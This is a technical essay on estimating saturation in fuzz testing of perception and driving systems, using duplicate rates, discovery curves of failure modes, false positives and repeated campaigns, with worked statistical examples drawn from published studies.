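Researchers have used the birthday calculation to show that some image generators produce less variety than they seem to. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a collection of pictures to produce new ones like them. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different pictures such a network can make. Nobody can search hundreds of thousands of images for repeats, but the birthday calculation needs only a few hundred. In their test, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs from a random batch of generated images, and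 a person judges whether any pair shows the same picture. They repeat this with further batches. If batches of size $s$ contain a duplicate about half the time, they estimate that the network can make about $s^2$ different images.

They tried it on networks trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For two of the networks, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which implies that each could produce about 160,000 different faces, fewer than the number of training photographs. A third network needed batches of 1,000, which implies a million. These are round figures, but by the birthday formula, a batch of $s$ faces drawn from $N$ has an even chance of containing a duplicate when $s^2 \approx 1.39N$, so batches of 400 imply about 115,000 faces and batches of 1,000 about 720,000.

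Their results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 are a good argument for counting each mutation separately, because a single rate for all ten would have hidden a hundredfold difference in the number of distinct images. One generator needed a batch of 500 images to produce a duplicate aeroplane, bird, deer or ship, but only 50 to produce a duplicate car or frog. By the $s^2$ rule, it can produce 250,000 different aeroplanes and 2,500 different cars.

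Arora and Zhang also describe how the test can mislead. If a generator produces one image 10 per cent of the time and otherwise draws from a huge pool, a batch of 20 will probably still contain a duplicate. Something similar happened with a network trained on pictures of bedrooms, where the same pattern of noise corrupted 43 of 900 images. Counting those as duplicates of one another would suggest a pool of at most about 440 images, but even the most similar pairs among the clean pictures didn't look alike.

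*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a review, notes that the birthday calculation assumes every image is equally likely. If some are likelier than others, the calculation gives only a lower bound on the size of the pool. Arora and Zhang wanted to show that the pool was small, which a lower bound alone can't do. They argue that a network that produces a few images far more often than others has failed to learn the variety of its training pictures anyway. A fuzzing tester usually wants to show that the pool is large, so a lower bound is what they need.

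Missed duplicates make the estimate too high instead. Arora and Zhang point out that a better measure of similarity could only find more matching pairs, which would lower their estimates. The choice of measure also determines what the test counts. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) compared images with FaceNet, a network that judges whether two pictures show the same face, and found duplicates in batches of 250 more than half the time. The resulting estimate of about 60,000 is closer to the number of distinct people than of distinct pictures.

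### From few duplicates to "not saturated"

Written out, the argument that Woodlief and colleagues based on their low duplicate rate goes like this:

1. Few of the tests were duplicates.
2. So the generator can still make many images that it has not yet made.
3. So fuzzing has not saturated.

The step from 1 to 2 is sound. The calculation above quantifies it, and unequal chances strengthen it because the pool is then larger than the estimate.

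Whether claim 3 follows from claim 2 depends on what saturation means. If it means running out of new inputs, claim 3 merely restates claim 2. If it means running out of new failing inputs, the argument also depends on how many images caused failures. In the campaign, 884 images made at least one system fail. Because the tests were random draws, unused images should fail about as often as used ones. A pool of 9.2 million would then contain about 54,000 failing images, nearly all of them not yet generated.

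If saturation means running out of new failure modes, 3 doesn't follow. If a perception system has ten failure modes that each show up in one test in 5,000, a campaign of 150,000 tests would trigger each mode about 30 times and almost certainly find all ten. If each mode shows up in only one test in a million, the same campaign would probably find only one or two. The duplicate count would be 1,228 in both cases.

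In the real campaign, all five systems also ran on the same 150,000 images, so they had the same duplicate rate, although EfficientPS failed more than twice as often as NVIDIA SemSeg. Woodlief and colleagues could have counted the duplicates before running any of the systems, so a developer can't use the duplicate rate to judge how many of a system's weaknesses remain unfound.

### What a high rate does establish

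A high duplicate rate supports a much firmer conclusion. Let $r$ be the chance that the next test is a repeat. If the system always gives the same answer to the same image, then

$$P(\text{new failure mode}) \le P(\text{new failing input}) \le P(\text{new input}) = 1 - r$$

When $r$ is 99 per cent, at most one further test in 100 can be expected to reveal a new failure of any kind, so running the same generator for longer is mostly a waste of time. In the 2022 campaign $r$ was about 1.6 per cent, so the bound allows new failure modes in up to 98.4 per cent of further tests, which is too loose to be useful. A high duplicate rate can show that a campaign is finished, but a low one can't show that more failure modes remain to be found.

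Even a high duplicate rate needs some checking. It means the generator will produce few new inputs per test, but a generator that strongly favours a few inputs may still have a great many rare ones left. The rate may also be high because of a simple mistake, such as restarting the program with the same random seed (the number that fixes its random choices), which makes it replay earlier tests. In a driving simulator, the same test may not turn out the same way twice, so a repeat can still reveal something. If none of these applies, it is sensible to give the generator new photographs or new mutations.

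Duplicates also waste computing time, but here the 1,228 repeats took only about 2.6 hours of the roughly 13 days needed to run all five systems. A generator could avoid this waste by keeping a list of the combinations it has used and skipping repeats. The tester should still count the skipped repeats, because otherwise the duplicate rate would be zero however small the pool was.

### Near-duplicates

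So far a duplicate has meant an exact repeat, which is easy to avoid without adding real variety. When the 2022 generator recolours a white car, it darkens the bright pixels by a random amount between 20 and 50 units of lightness. If it picks whole numbers, each new hue has 31 versions. If it picks decimals, the number of versions is practically unlimited, so two tests will almost never have the same settings, even though nobody could tell most of the pictures apart. Comparing the finished pictures instead of the settings would catch some of these repeats, because image files round colours to a limited number of values.

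This problem is worse in driving simulators. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) observe in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that positions and speeds are real numbers within a range, so the number of possible tests explodes. Exact duplicates almost never occur, so a duplicate rate of zero doesn't show how thoroughly a campaign has covered the range.

The usual remedy is to count two tests as duplicates if they are close enough, but then the rate depends on what counts as close. Suppose a campaign runs 150,000 driving tests, each described by four randomly chosen numbers, such as one speed and three distances. If the tester divides each number's range into 10 steps, there are 10,000 combinations, the campaign has tried each about 15 times, and practically every further test is a duplicate. With 100 steps, there are 100 million combinations, and fewer than one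 in 1,000 of the campaign's tests is a duplicate.

The duplicate rate of the 2022 campaign varies just as much with the definition of a duplicate. If duplicates are tests with exactly the same image, the rate is 0.82 per cent. If they are tests that reuse a street, it is at least 97.7 per cent, because 150,000 tests shared 3,433 streets. Both figures are correct, but a test that pastes a new car into a familiar street counts as new under the first definition and as a duplicate under the second.

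A natural choice of tolerance is one small enough that tests within it have the same outcome. For driving software, that can be very small. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, on merging into a main road from a standstill while another vehicle approached. With 20 metres of clear road beyond the merging point, the program waited safely when the other vehicle was 200 metres away and merged safely when it was 210 metres away, but at 205 metres there was an accident. A tester who discarded tests within 10 metres of an earlier one before running them could easily have discarded the 205-metre test and missed the accident.

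### Removing duplicates after the tests have run

Grouping the results afterwards avoids that risk. *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that searches for simulated traffic situations in which Apollo, a driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, breaks a safety or comfort rule. The tool groups rule violations after the simulations have run, although the abstract refers to eliminating "duplicate tests". It compares collisions by location, the car's speed, the side that was hit, and the type, size and speed of the other road user. It compares other violations, such as hard braking, by location, speed, duration and severity. A clustering algorithm then groups similar violations, and each group is counted once.

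This reduced 5,617 violations to 1,146, so about 80 per cent were duplicates by this definition. The share varied with the kind of violation, from about 84 per cent for hard braking (1,514 cases reduced to 240) to about 49 per cent for collisions (122 reduced to 62). An overall rate would be as hard to interpret here as one that combines three mutations.

The figure of 1,146 probably still overstates the number of different problems. It is the sum of the counts from 20 runs, five on each of four maps, so a violation that turned up in all five runs on a map counts five times. Location is also one of the features, so the same mistake at two junctions can count as two. Three of the researchers checked the groups from 10 randomly chosen runs by comparing the features and replaying the simulations. They checked whether the violations within each group were alike, but not whether two groups shared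 a cause.

The opposite problem, tests that look different but are equivalent, can inflate a failure count even more. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, give an example from their earlier analysis of DoppelTest, a tool in which every vehicle runs the driving program under test. DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only 4 of the 52 were distinct, and the other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that didn't affect how the tested car should drive.

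A check for exact repeats would count all 52 as different. A check for similar settings might too, because adding a truck on a distant road changes the description of a scenario considerably. In the Autoware tests, by contrast, moving one vehicle by 5 metres made the difference between an accident and a safe merge. The distance between settings is therefore a poor guide to whether two scenarios are meaningfully different. To recognise the 48 variants, a tester has to analyse each accident and work out which objects were relevant to the driving program, rather than compare inputs.

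## The discovery curve and what its shape shows

The slope of the discovery curve is the rate at which tests find new items. Unlike the duplicate rate, the curve depends on the system's outputs. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a two-part article on conventional software, counts unique bugs, such as distinct crashes. Woodlief and colleagues counted failing tests, which largely determines what their curve can show.

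### The expected shape for each count

Suppose the generator picks every test at random and in the same way throughout, as the 2022 generator did. Let $p$ be the chance that a test fails and $m$ the number of tests. Each test adds $p$ to the expected number of failures, whatever the earlier tests found, so

$$E[\text{failing tests}] = mp$$

This is a straight line. If the tester counts each failing image only once, the line eventually bends, because repeats add nothing. With $N$ equally likely inputs, of which $pN$ fail, the expected number of different failing inputs is

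$$pN\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^m\right] \approx mp\left(1-\frac{m}{2N}\right)$$

For a pool of 9.2 million images, the size estimated from the duplicates, the discovery curve is 0.8 per cent below a straight line after 150,000 tests. In a campaign with 884 failing images, that is a difference of about seven images, too few to see on a plot. The slope would take more than 6 million tests to fall by half.

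Failure modes behave differently. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a test reveals mode $i$. One test misses the mode with chance $1-q_i$, and $m$ tests all miss it with chance $(1-q_i)^m$, so the campaign has found it with chance $1-(1-q_i)^m$. Adding these chances over all the modes gives

$$E[\text{modes found}] = \sum_i \left[1-(1-q_i)^m\right]$$

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, use this formula for ordinary software and compare each test to drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back. New colours appear often at first and then rarely, because most later draws repeat earlier colours. The expected number of new modes from the next test is $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^m$, which shrinks with every test. The curve therefore gradually levels off at the total number of modes the generator can reveal.

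If every failing test belongs to exactly one mode, the two curves start with the same slope, since the first failure is always the first in its mode. The curves separate after that.

Ordinary software has countable items that give a curve of the second sort. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image-processing library for a week and counted the distinct paths inputs took through the code. AFL found 4,944 paths in the first 12 hours, using 64 million inputs. It found only 448 more in the rest of the week, using over 900 million more inputs.

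Both formulas assume that the chances stay fixed during the campaign. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) uses the same assumption to put an upper limit on the number of tests after which code coverage barely improves. The calculation needs only the number of statements or branches in the program, so a tester can do it before running any tests. It doesn't apply to fuzzers that learn from earlier results. It also doesn't help with failure modes, because nobody can count them in advance.

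### A system with 20 failure modes

Suppose a perception system has 20 failure modes, 5 that each show up in one test in 1,000 and 15 that each show up in one test in 100,000. No test shows two modes at once, so the chance that a test fails is

$$p = \frac{5}{1{,}000} + \frac{15}{100{,}000} = 0.00515$$

The table gives the expected results for campaigns of different lengths, ignoring duplicates.

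| Tests run | Failing tests | Failure modes found | Chance that the next failure is of a new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 3.3 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 52 | 6.4 | 2.6% |
| 75,000 | 386 | 12.9 | 1.4% |
| 150,000 | 772 | 16.7 | 0.6% |
| 300,000 | 1,545 | 19.3 | 0.1% |
| 600,000 | 3,090 | 20.0 | under 0.01% |

Between 75,000 and 150,000 tests, the expected number of failing tests doubles from 386 to 772, while the expected number of modes rises only from 12.9 to 16.7. Between 300,000 and 600,000 tests, the expected number of failing tests doubles again, but the expected number of modes rises by less than one.

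The five common modes cause 97 per cent of the failing tests, and the campaign has almost certainly found all five by the 10,000th test. After that, nearly all new failing tests are further examples of these five modes.

### What the 2022 curve supports

Woodlief and colleagues plotted the number of failing tests with a drop of 5 points or more. The number was still rising at 150,000 tests, which shows that $p$ is above zero for such failures. It also shows that the generator was not running out of new inputs, as the low duplicate count had already shown. The curve would have looked the same if the campaign had found every failure mode in its first 10,000 tests.

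The curve of failing tests cannot distinguish a system with one common failure mode from a system with thousands of rare ones. In a hypothetical example, one system has a single failure mode that appears in 0.515 per cent of tests, and another has 5,150 modes that each appear in one test in a million. Both fail 0.515 per cent of the time, so they have the same expected curve, with about 772 failures after 150,000 tests. By then, testing has found the first system's only mode, probably within the first few hundred tests. It has found about 717 of the second system's modes, and more than 4,400 remain undiscovered.

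The curve therefore shows that fuzzing has not saturated if saturation means running out of failing inputs, but it can't settle the question if saturation means running out of failure modes. Woodlief and colleagues don't distinguish the two. They describe an effective mutation as one that "finds a potential SUT failure mode" (SUT means the system under test), but they measure effectiveness by counting failing tests, which comes close to treating each failing image as a separate failure mode.

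The curve does set an upper limit on the chance that another test reveals a new failure mode, because every new mode requires a failing test. EfficientPS failed about once in 314 tests, counting all drops above 1 point, so we can expect at most about one further test in 314 to reveal a new mode. This limit can be very loose. In the 20-mode example it stays at one in 194, but after 150,000 tests the true chance of a new mode is about one in 30,000. The limit becomes useful when failures almost stop, because new modes must then be at least as rare.

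### Why more failing images can still be useful

Woodlief and colleagues' points about failing tests are still worth knowing. Another 150,000 tests from the same generator would probably produce close to 900 more failing images. Even if all of them showed known errors, they would have at least two uses.

The first is retraining. A developer can learn of a weakness from one picture of a truck that the network labels as a building, but the network usually needs many examples to unlearn it. Vekariya and colleagues retrained image classifiers on the failing images their fuzzers produced. Average accuracy on other failing images rose from 2.8 to 80.4 per cent across four image collections. These other images came from the same starting collections and the same kinds of alteration, such as fog and blur, so the gain may be smaller for new scenes. Average accuracy on the unaltered test images fell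 by only 0.37 percentage points, but this comparison favours retraining because the fuzzers had made the retraining images by altering those same test images.

Finding more failures also makes the estimated failure rate more precise. For EfficientPS, 477 failures in 150,000 tests give a rate of 0.32 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.29 to 0.35. Four times as many tests would halve the width of that range. The rate of extreme failures is proportionally much less certain because it is based on only 20 cases, so more tests would improve that estimate more.

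The slope of the curve estimates the failure rate, so it is a reasonable way to compare systems on the same images, as Woodlief and colleagues did.

### Flat stretches before a rare mode appears

A developer who counts failure modes instead can make the opposite mistake and stop too early. Suppose each of the 15 rare modes in the example shows up in one test in 10 million instead of one in 100,000. The campaign will probably find the five common modes within a few thousand tests. There is then about an 80 per cent chance that the curve stays flat until 150,000 tests, with three-quarters of the modes still undiscovered.

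The second part of Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* analyses this case for software bugs. If a program has $a_0$ common bugs and $a_1$ much rarer ones, a curve with a ceiling of $a_0$ fits the early data very well, although the true ceiling is $a_0 + a_1$. Microsoft concludes that short-term predictions are possible, but that nobody can predict how many bugs a fuzzer would find if it ran forever, because there might always be another group of bugs too rare to have appeared yet.

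A mode seen in only one test in 10 million can still matter, because the generator doesn't produce scenes at roughly the rate they occur on the road. A scene may be rare in the campaign because only one of the 3,433 photographs contains the right kind of vehicle, even if such vehicles are common in another city.

Flat stretches also occur by chance when the missing modes are less rare. In the original example, after 150,000 tests, there is about a 15 per cent chance that the next 75,000 reveal no new mode, a flat stretch half as long as the campaign up to that point. In about 85 per cent of campaigns with such a stretch, at least one mode would still be missing.

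The time since the last discovery is even less reliable. Böhme estimated that discovery slowed between hours 12 and 24 of the image-library campaign, with the expected wait for a new path growing from about a minute and a half to a quarter of an hour. Yet the time since AFL's last new path was 18 minutes at hour 12 and 31 seconds at hour 24, which would suggest that discovery had sped up. A single wait varies too much to show the trend. In this campaign, discovery rates calculated from single waits sometimes changed by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

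Over longer periods, the curve's shape may reflect changes in the software or in how much testing it gets. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Among projects with more than 200 bugs, many had long periods of slow growth broken by short bursts of discovery. Developers kept changing these programs, and the service gave more computing time to targets where it was reaching new code, which steepens the bursts and flattens the quiet periods. A fixed perception system tested by random draws has neither of these influences, so a flat stretch in its curve is not by itself a reason to expect a burst.

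The order of the tests can also produce a plateau. If Woodlief and colleagues had first run all the tests that added cars, then those that added people, then those that recoloured cars, the failure count would have reached 877 after 50,000 tests, 1,157 after 100,000 and 1,210 after 150,000. The curve would level off only because recolouring rarely causes failures, yet it would look almost saturated. Averaging over shuffled orders, as they did, avoids this.

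### Plateaus that depend on the axis

The choice of horizontal axis can change the impression a curve gives. Böhme and Falk ran two fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time, to measure how much testing is needed to make new finds. In most cases, each doubling of the number of tests added roughly the same number of new finds, or fewer. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, a constant number of new finds per doubling appears as a straight rising line.

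Suppose a campaign finds three new failure modes each time the number of tests doubles. It finds three between 750 and 1,500 tests and another three between 75,000 and 150,000. On a linear axis that ends at 150,000, the first interval takes up 0.5 per cent of the width and the second takes up half, so the curve rises steeply and then looks nearly flat. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve is a straight line with no sign of slowing.

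The linear plot shows how many more tests are needed to find the next mode, which is about 39,000 after 150,000 tests. On the logarithmic plot, the line is straight and shows no sign of levelling off, although it must do so eventually if the set of modes is fixed. A logarithmic axis is a poor choice for failing tests, because it makes a constant failure rate look like a curve that keeps getting steeper.

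Some discovery curves are flat on both linear and logarithmic time axes. For the network analyser Wireshark, Böhme and Falk found no difference in one measure of code coverage between 8 machines and 64 machines running for 45 minutes. They simulated the extra machines by compressing the timings of longer campaigns, so in effect this measure did not rise between the 6th hour and the 48th. Such a curve is better evidence of a plateau than one that flattens only on a linear axis, but it doesn't guarantee one. For another program, libxml2, coverage unexpectedly began to rise faster, and three-month campaigns showed two distinct phases of growth.

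### When a guided search gets stuck

When a fuzzer uses earlier results to choose later tests, the chances $p$ and $q_i$ change during the campaign, and the expected curve can bend upwards as well as downwards. In Böhme's campaign, AFL had run 70.5 per cent of the library's program statements after 10 minutes. An extrapolation from those 10 minutes predicted 71.7 per cent after 15 minutes, but AFL actually reached 83.3 per cent. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive choice of inputs.

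Guidance can also keep a search in one region, where it repeatedly finds the same failures. *Dance of the ADS* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) compared three tools that search for driving scenarios in which a car's software makes mistakes. Each tool tested Autoware in a simulator for six hours on each of three types of road. The table gives the number of failing scenarios, along with the number of distinct collision types on the straight road.

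| Tool | Straight road | Collision types on the straight road | Crossroads | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 60 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| SAMOTA | 9 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| ScenarioFuzz (their own tool) | 33 | 5 | 25 | 40 |

On the straight road, AV-Fuzzer found the most failures but only two types of collision. It steers other vehicles to cut in front of the tested car, and it produced many versions of the same manoeuvre. Of its 60 failures, 28 were red-light violations, which Wang and colleagues trace mainly to Autoware failing to recognise any traffic lights in the simulator. A curve of failing scenarios would have kept rising largely because of one defect and two manoeuvres.

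At the crossroads, the same tool's curve would have been flat at zero because the vehicles it steered never crossed the tested car's path. The other two tools found 12 and 25 failures there, so a tester who stopped because of the flat curve would have missed them all.

Wang and colleagues also report that a version of their tool with purely random mutations tended to stall at about the third hour, while a version that searched near the most troublesome scenarios did better. This evidence is weaker because a six-hour campaign contained only about 70 simulations, so a half-hour stall would cover about six tests.

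Some testers track a proxy for failures, which can also level off. Vekariya and colleagues stopped each campaign after 15,000 rounds because their measures of the network's internal behaviour had levelled off and they expected further rounds to find fewer and fewer failures. Under the TensorFuzz strategy, though, few of the starting images had led to a failure by then. The measures may have levelled off because there was little new behaviour left to find, or because the search had barely explored most of the starting images.

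Running a different generator on the same system can help decide between these explanations. *FunFuzz* (2026) compares three fuzzers over 24 hours on the compiler GCC. Fuzz4All's curve of distinct failures levelled off early, but FunFuzz was still finding new failures at the end, including many that the other two had missed. Fuzz4All's plateau therefore came from its own limits, not from a shortage of failures in GCC. Microsoft similarly reports from experience that after a sophisticated fuzzer has run millions of tests, someone with a new five-line fuzzer may still find many good bugs.

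### How false positives keep a curve rising

False positives make a curve of cumulative test failures steeper. If each test has chance $p_r$ of producing a failure on a realistic image and chance $p_u$ of producing one on an unrealistic image, the expected number of failures after $m$ tests is $m(p_r + p_u)$. Even if a developer repaired every real weakness, the curve would still rise at the rate $p_u$.

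For four of the five systems in the 2022 study, about half or more of the plotted failures were false positives. Removing them would lower the curves without bending them, because a random generator produces false positives at a steady rate. The curve would still rise for any system with realistic failures.

False positives can do more harm to a count of failure modes, because they can form modes of their own. Suppose the system with 20 real modes also appears to have 30 that come from flaws in the generator, each with a one in 300,000 chance of appearing in any one test. Between 300,000 and 600,000 tests, the expected total rises from about 38 to 46. On average, fewer than one of those eight new modes is real, yet the rise makes the campaign look well worth continuing.

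### What a plot needs to show

The curve is evidence about failure modes only if its vertical axis counts them, after false positives are removed and under a grouping rule that the tester fixed beforehand. The horizontal axis should show the number of tests, since hours also depend on hardware speed. A linear scale on this axis helps in deciding whether to run another 150,000 tests, and a logarithmic version beside it helps show whether an apparent plateau comes from the scale. The tester should also say whether earlier results guided later tests, because the expected shapes above hold only if they didn't.

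A discovery curve is stronger evidence when it rises than when it is flat. If the last 20,000 tests revealed two confirmed new modes, the campaign had not found every mode before those tests. A flat stretch only limits how often the unseen modes can occur. If the tester decides in advance to run $L$ more random tests and they reveal no new mode, the combined chance of all the unseen modes is probably below $3/L$ per test, because with a higher chance, $L$ tests would reveal nothing new less than 5 per cent of the time. For 75,000 tests the limit is one in 25,000, which still leaves room for 15 unseen modes with a chance of one in 375,000 each.

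Woodlief and colleagues could have drawn a plot of this kind without running another test. They had already marked the false positives among the failures they plotted, so they only needed to group the remaining failures and redraw the curve.

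## Averaging over test orders and random seeds

A curve from one fuzzing campaign describes only that campaign, and another run of the same generator would have given a somewhat different curve. Testers therefore average several curves, which they can get by shuffling the tests of one campaign or by running new campaigns with different random seeds. The two averages can look alike on a plot, but averaging over shuffles only reduces the effect of test order within one campaign, while averaging over seeds estimates the generator's average curve across campaigns.

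### Where chance enters

Chance enters a campaign in at least five places, and no single procedure varies them all.

| Source of chance | How a tester can vary it | In the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the tests | Shuffle one campaign's tests | Probably 10 orders |
| Which tests the generator draws | Run a new campaign with a new random seed | Probably one set of 150,000 |
| Starting images | Use other photographs | One collection of 3,433 |
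| The simulator's own variation | Run the same test again | No simulator |
| Seed used to train the network | Train the network again with a new seed | One trained copy of each system |

Yang, Zhou and Chen note in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that simulated vehicles can behave differently when the same scenario runs twice. They used a simulator setting that reduces this variation but cannot remove it.

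A network usually starts from random weights and sees its training images in random order, so two copies trained on the same photographs with different seeds can make different mistakes. A developer who tests one copy and releases a retrained one can't assume that both fail in the same ways.

Fuzzers for ordinary software have additional sources of randomness. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) lists process scheduling, the clock, and files shared with other programs. *The unbearable randomness of fuzzing* (Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, 2026) presents the first comprehensive study of such sources, which it calls "often unforeseen and uncontrollable".

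### Shuffling the tests of one campaign

Suppose a campaign of $n$ tests produced $F$ failures. Put the tests in random order and look at the first $m$. Each failing test has a chance of $m/n$ of being among them, so

$$E[\text{failures in the first } m \text{ tests}] = \frac{mF}{n}$$

This is an exact straight line, no matter when the failures originally occurred. Every shuffled curve also ends at the same point, because every order contains the same $F$ failures.

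The average therefore rises until the last test for any campaign with at least one failure. Suppose a guided fuzzer, which uses earlier results to choose later tests, finds 100 failures in its first 10,000 tests and none in the next 90,000. Its real curve is flat for those last 90,000 tests, but the shuffled average gains one failure per 1,000 tests throughout. Shuffling a guided campaign removes the slowdown that the tester is looking for. Independent random draws from an unchanging generator have no such trend to remove.

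A curve of failure modes can still bend after shuffling. If $N_i$ of the campaign's tests revealed mode $i$, the first $m$ tests miss that mode only if all of them come from the other $n - N_i$. Adding up the chances of not missing each mode gives

$$E[\text{modes in the first } m \text{ tests}] = \sum_i \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-N_i}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\right] \approx \sum_i \left[1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{N_i}\right]$$

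where $\binom{n}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose $m$ tests from $n$. The approximation works when each $N_i$ is small beside $n$. Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction. They use it to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes, by working out how many species a large sample would have contained had it been smaller. The two formulas give the average over all possible orders, so a tester doesn't need to shuffle anything.

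As an illustration, suppose the 477 failures of EfficientPS belonged to four modes, with 400, 60, 16 and 1 failures.

| Tests | Average number of failures | Average number of modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 15,000 | 48 | 2.9 |
| 75,000 | 239 | 3.5 |
| 150,000 | 477 | 4 |

The mode with only one failure adds half a mode to the average at 75,000 tests, because that failure falls in the first half of the campaign in half of all orders. The average can't exceed four, the number of modes the campaign found, because shuffling the tests can't reveal a mode that the campaign missed.

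### Running new campaigns

New campaigns show how much the total itself varies. If each test fails independently with chance $p$, the standard deviation of the number of failures, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} \approx \sqrt{F}$$

when failures are rare. For 477 failures this is about 22. The next table compares it with the variation between shuffled orders, which carries an extra factor of $\sqrt{(n-m)/(n-1)}$.

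| Tests | Average number of failures | Typical variation between shuffled orders | Typical variation between new campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| 75,000 | 239 | 11 | 15 |
| 135,000 | 429 | 7 | 21 |
| 150,000 | 477 | 0 | 22 |

A band drawn around shuffled curves narrows to zero width at the last test, which is where the tester has to decide whether to continue. It does so even though the total, 477, is itself a chance result. A second campaign's total would typically differ by about 31, and anything from roughly 415 to 540 would be unremarkable.

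The same calculation supports the study's finding that EfficientPS had more failures than NVIDIA SemSeg. The difference was 266 failures, about ten times what chance in the draws would typically produce. EfficientPS would almost certainly still have more failures with new seeds, but it might not if both networks were retrained, because the study tested only one trained copy of each.

The square-root rule fails for guided fuzzers because an early lucky find can influence thousands of later tests. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared the fuzzer AFL with a modified version, AFLFast, on the small utility program nm. In one pair of runs, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast, so a tester relying on the single pair would have chosen the worse fuzzer. The square-root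 rule would predict a typical variation of only 20 around an average of 400. A tester therefore has to repeat a guided fuzzing campaign to learn how much its results vary.

### What the ten permutations were

Woodlief and colleagues write that their graph shows "the average of 10 permutations to control for parameter selection randomness". They probably shuffled one set of 150,000 tests ten times, since a permutation is a reordering and they report generating 150,000 tests. Ten separate campaigns would have required 1.5 million tests and over four months of computing on one machine, which they would probably have mentioned.

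Shuffling fits their stated purpose less well, because it doesn't change the parameters, which are choices such as which street and which car to combine. They also say that they tried to control for random components through "repeated executions", but this may refer only to their timing measurements, for which they generated 100 tests ten times. The paper doesn't settle the matter, but the researchers published their code, and the script that drew the graph would settle it.

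If they did shuffle, averaging removed the chance effects of test order, including the false plateau that would appear if all the recolouring tests came last. It also made the five curves smoother and easier to compare. But shuffling also made the expected curve $mF/n$, apart from the negligible effect of duplicates, so the curve was bound to be still rising at 150,000 tests.

If they instead ran ten campaigns, the expected curve would be almost the same straight line. The ten end points would have shown how much the total varies, but the paper does not report their spread.

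### Changing the starting material

Changing only the seeds can miss a larger source of variation, the choice of photographs. Suppose 480 failures came from 48 troublesome streets, ten from each. Another collection of the same size might have a few more or fewer such streets, so the total would typically vary by about 70, compared with 22 for new seeds on the same photographs. Counting failures per photograph would show whether they are concentrated like this, without further tests.

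In conventional fuzzing, the starting file can matter more than the choice of fuzzer. Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast produced more than 1,000 crashes in nm when it started from an empty file. It produced 24 when it started from a small non-empty file, a count statistically indistinguishable from AFL's 23.

Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in driving software. For each of two simulated towns, they used two sets of 100 starting scenarios, produced by the same procedure with different random seeds. They gave five fuzzers these same sets and let each fuzzer run for ten hours. The table shows some of the results, with each cell giving the number of distinct rule violations from the first and the second starting set.

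| Fuzzer | Driving program | Town01 | Town05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM-Fuzzer | InterFuser | 54, 54 | 113, 119 |
| DriveFuzz | InterFuser | 69, 57 | 62, 64 |
| ScenarioFuzz | InterFuser | 84, 78 | 70, 61 |
| SAMOTA | LMDrive | 46, 32 | 10, 50 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the starting scenarios have a substantial influence. The evidence supports this well for the choice of town, since TM-Fuzzer found about twice as many violations in Town05 and its two results in each town agree closely. Yang and colleagues suggest that Town05's multi-lane roads suit TM-Fuzzer's method of adding traffic around the tested car.

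The evidence about different starting sets within one town is weaker, because each fuzzer apparently ran only once from each set. Five fuzzers running for ten hours on each of ten combinations of driving program and starting set would take 500 hours, about the reported total. With one run per set, the effect of the set can't be separated from chance. In Town05, ScenarioFuzz beat DriveFuzz 70 to 62 from the first set and lost 61 to 64 from the second. Differences that small could easily be chance. SAMOTA's results of 10 and 50 are too far apart for the square-root rule to explain as chance, but SAMOTA is a guided search, so two runs from the same set might also have differed a great deal.

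Separating the two effects takes several runs from each starting set. If results from the same set differ about as much as results from different sets, the choice of set matters little.

### How many campaigns to run

Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found that nearly three-fifths seemed to compare single runs. They recommended enough repeats for a statistical test and used 30 themselves. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that researchers treated anything from three to 20 runs as enough and often skipped the statistical test. Their review also summarises another guideline, which is to run each program at least ten times for at least 12 hours, and preferably 20 times for 24 hours.

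Three campaigns are too few to measure variation. If totals are normally distributed, the true standard deviation may be anywhere from half to about six times the value calculated from three campaigns, with 95 per cent confidence. With ten campaigns the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times, and with 30 it is 0.8 to 1.3. Ten is a reasonable minimum, and going from ten to 30 narrows the range much less than going from three to ten.

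For the systems in the 2022 study, ten campaigns of 150,000 tests would take between about ten days (HRNetV2+OCR) and two months (NVIDIA SemSeg) on one machine. If the generator draws at random, a tester can avoid most of this running time. The square-root rule gives the variation in failing tests, and the tester can check it by cutting one campaign into ten blocks of 15,000 tests, each with the same mix of mutations. A guided fuzzer still needs separate campaigns, because later blocks depend on earlier ones.

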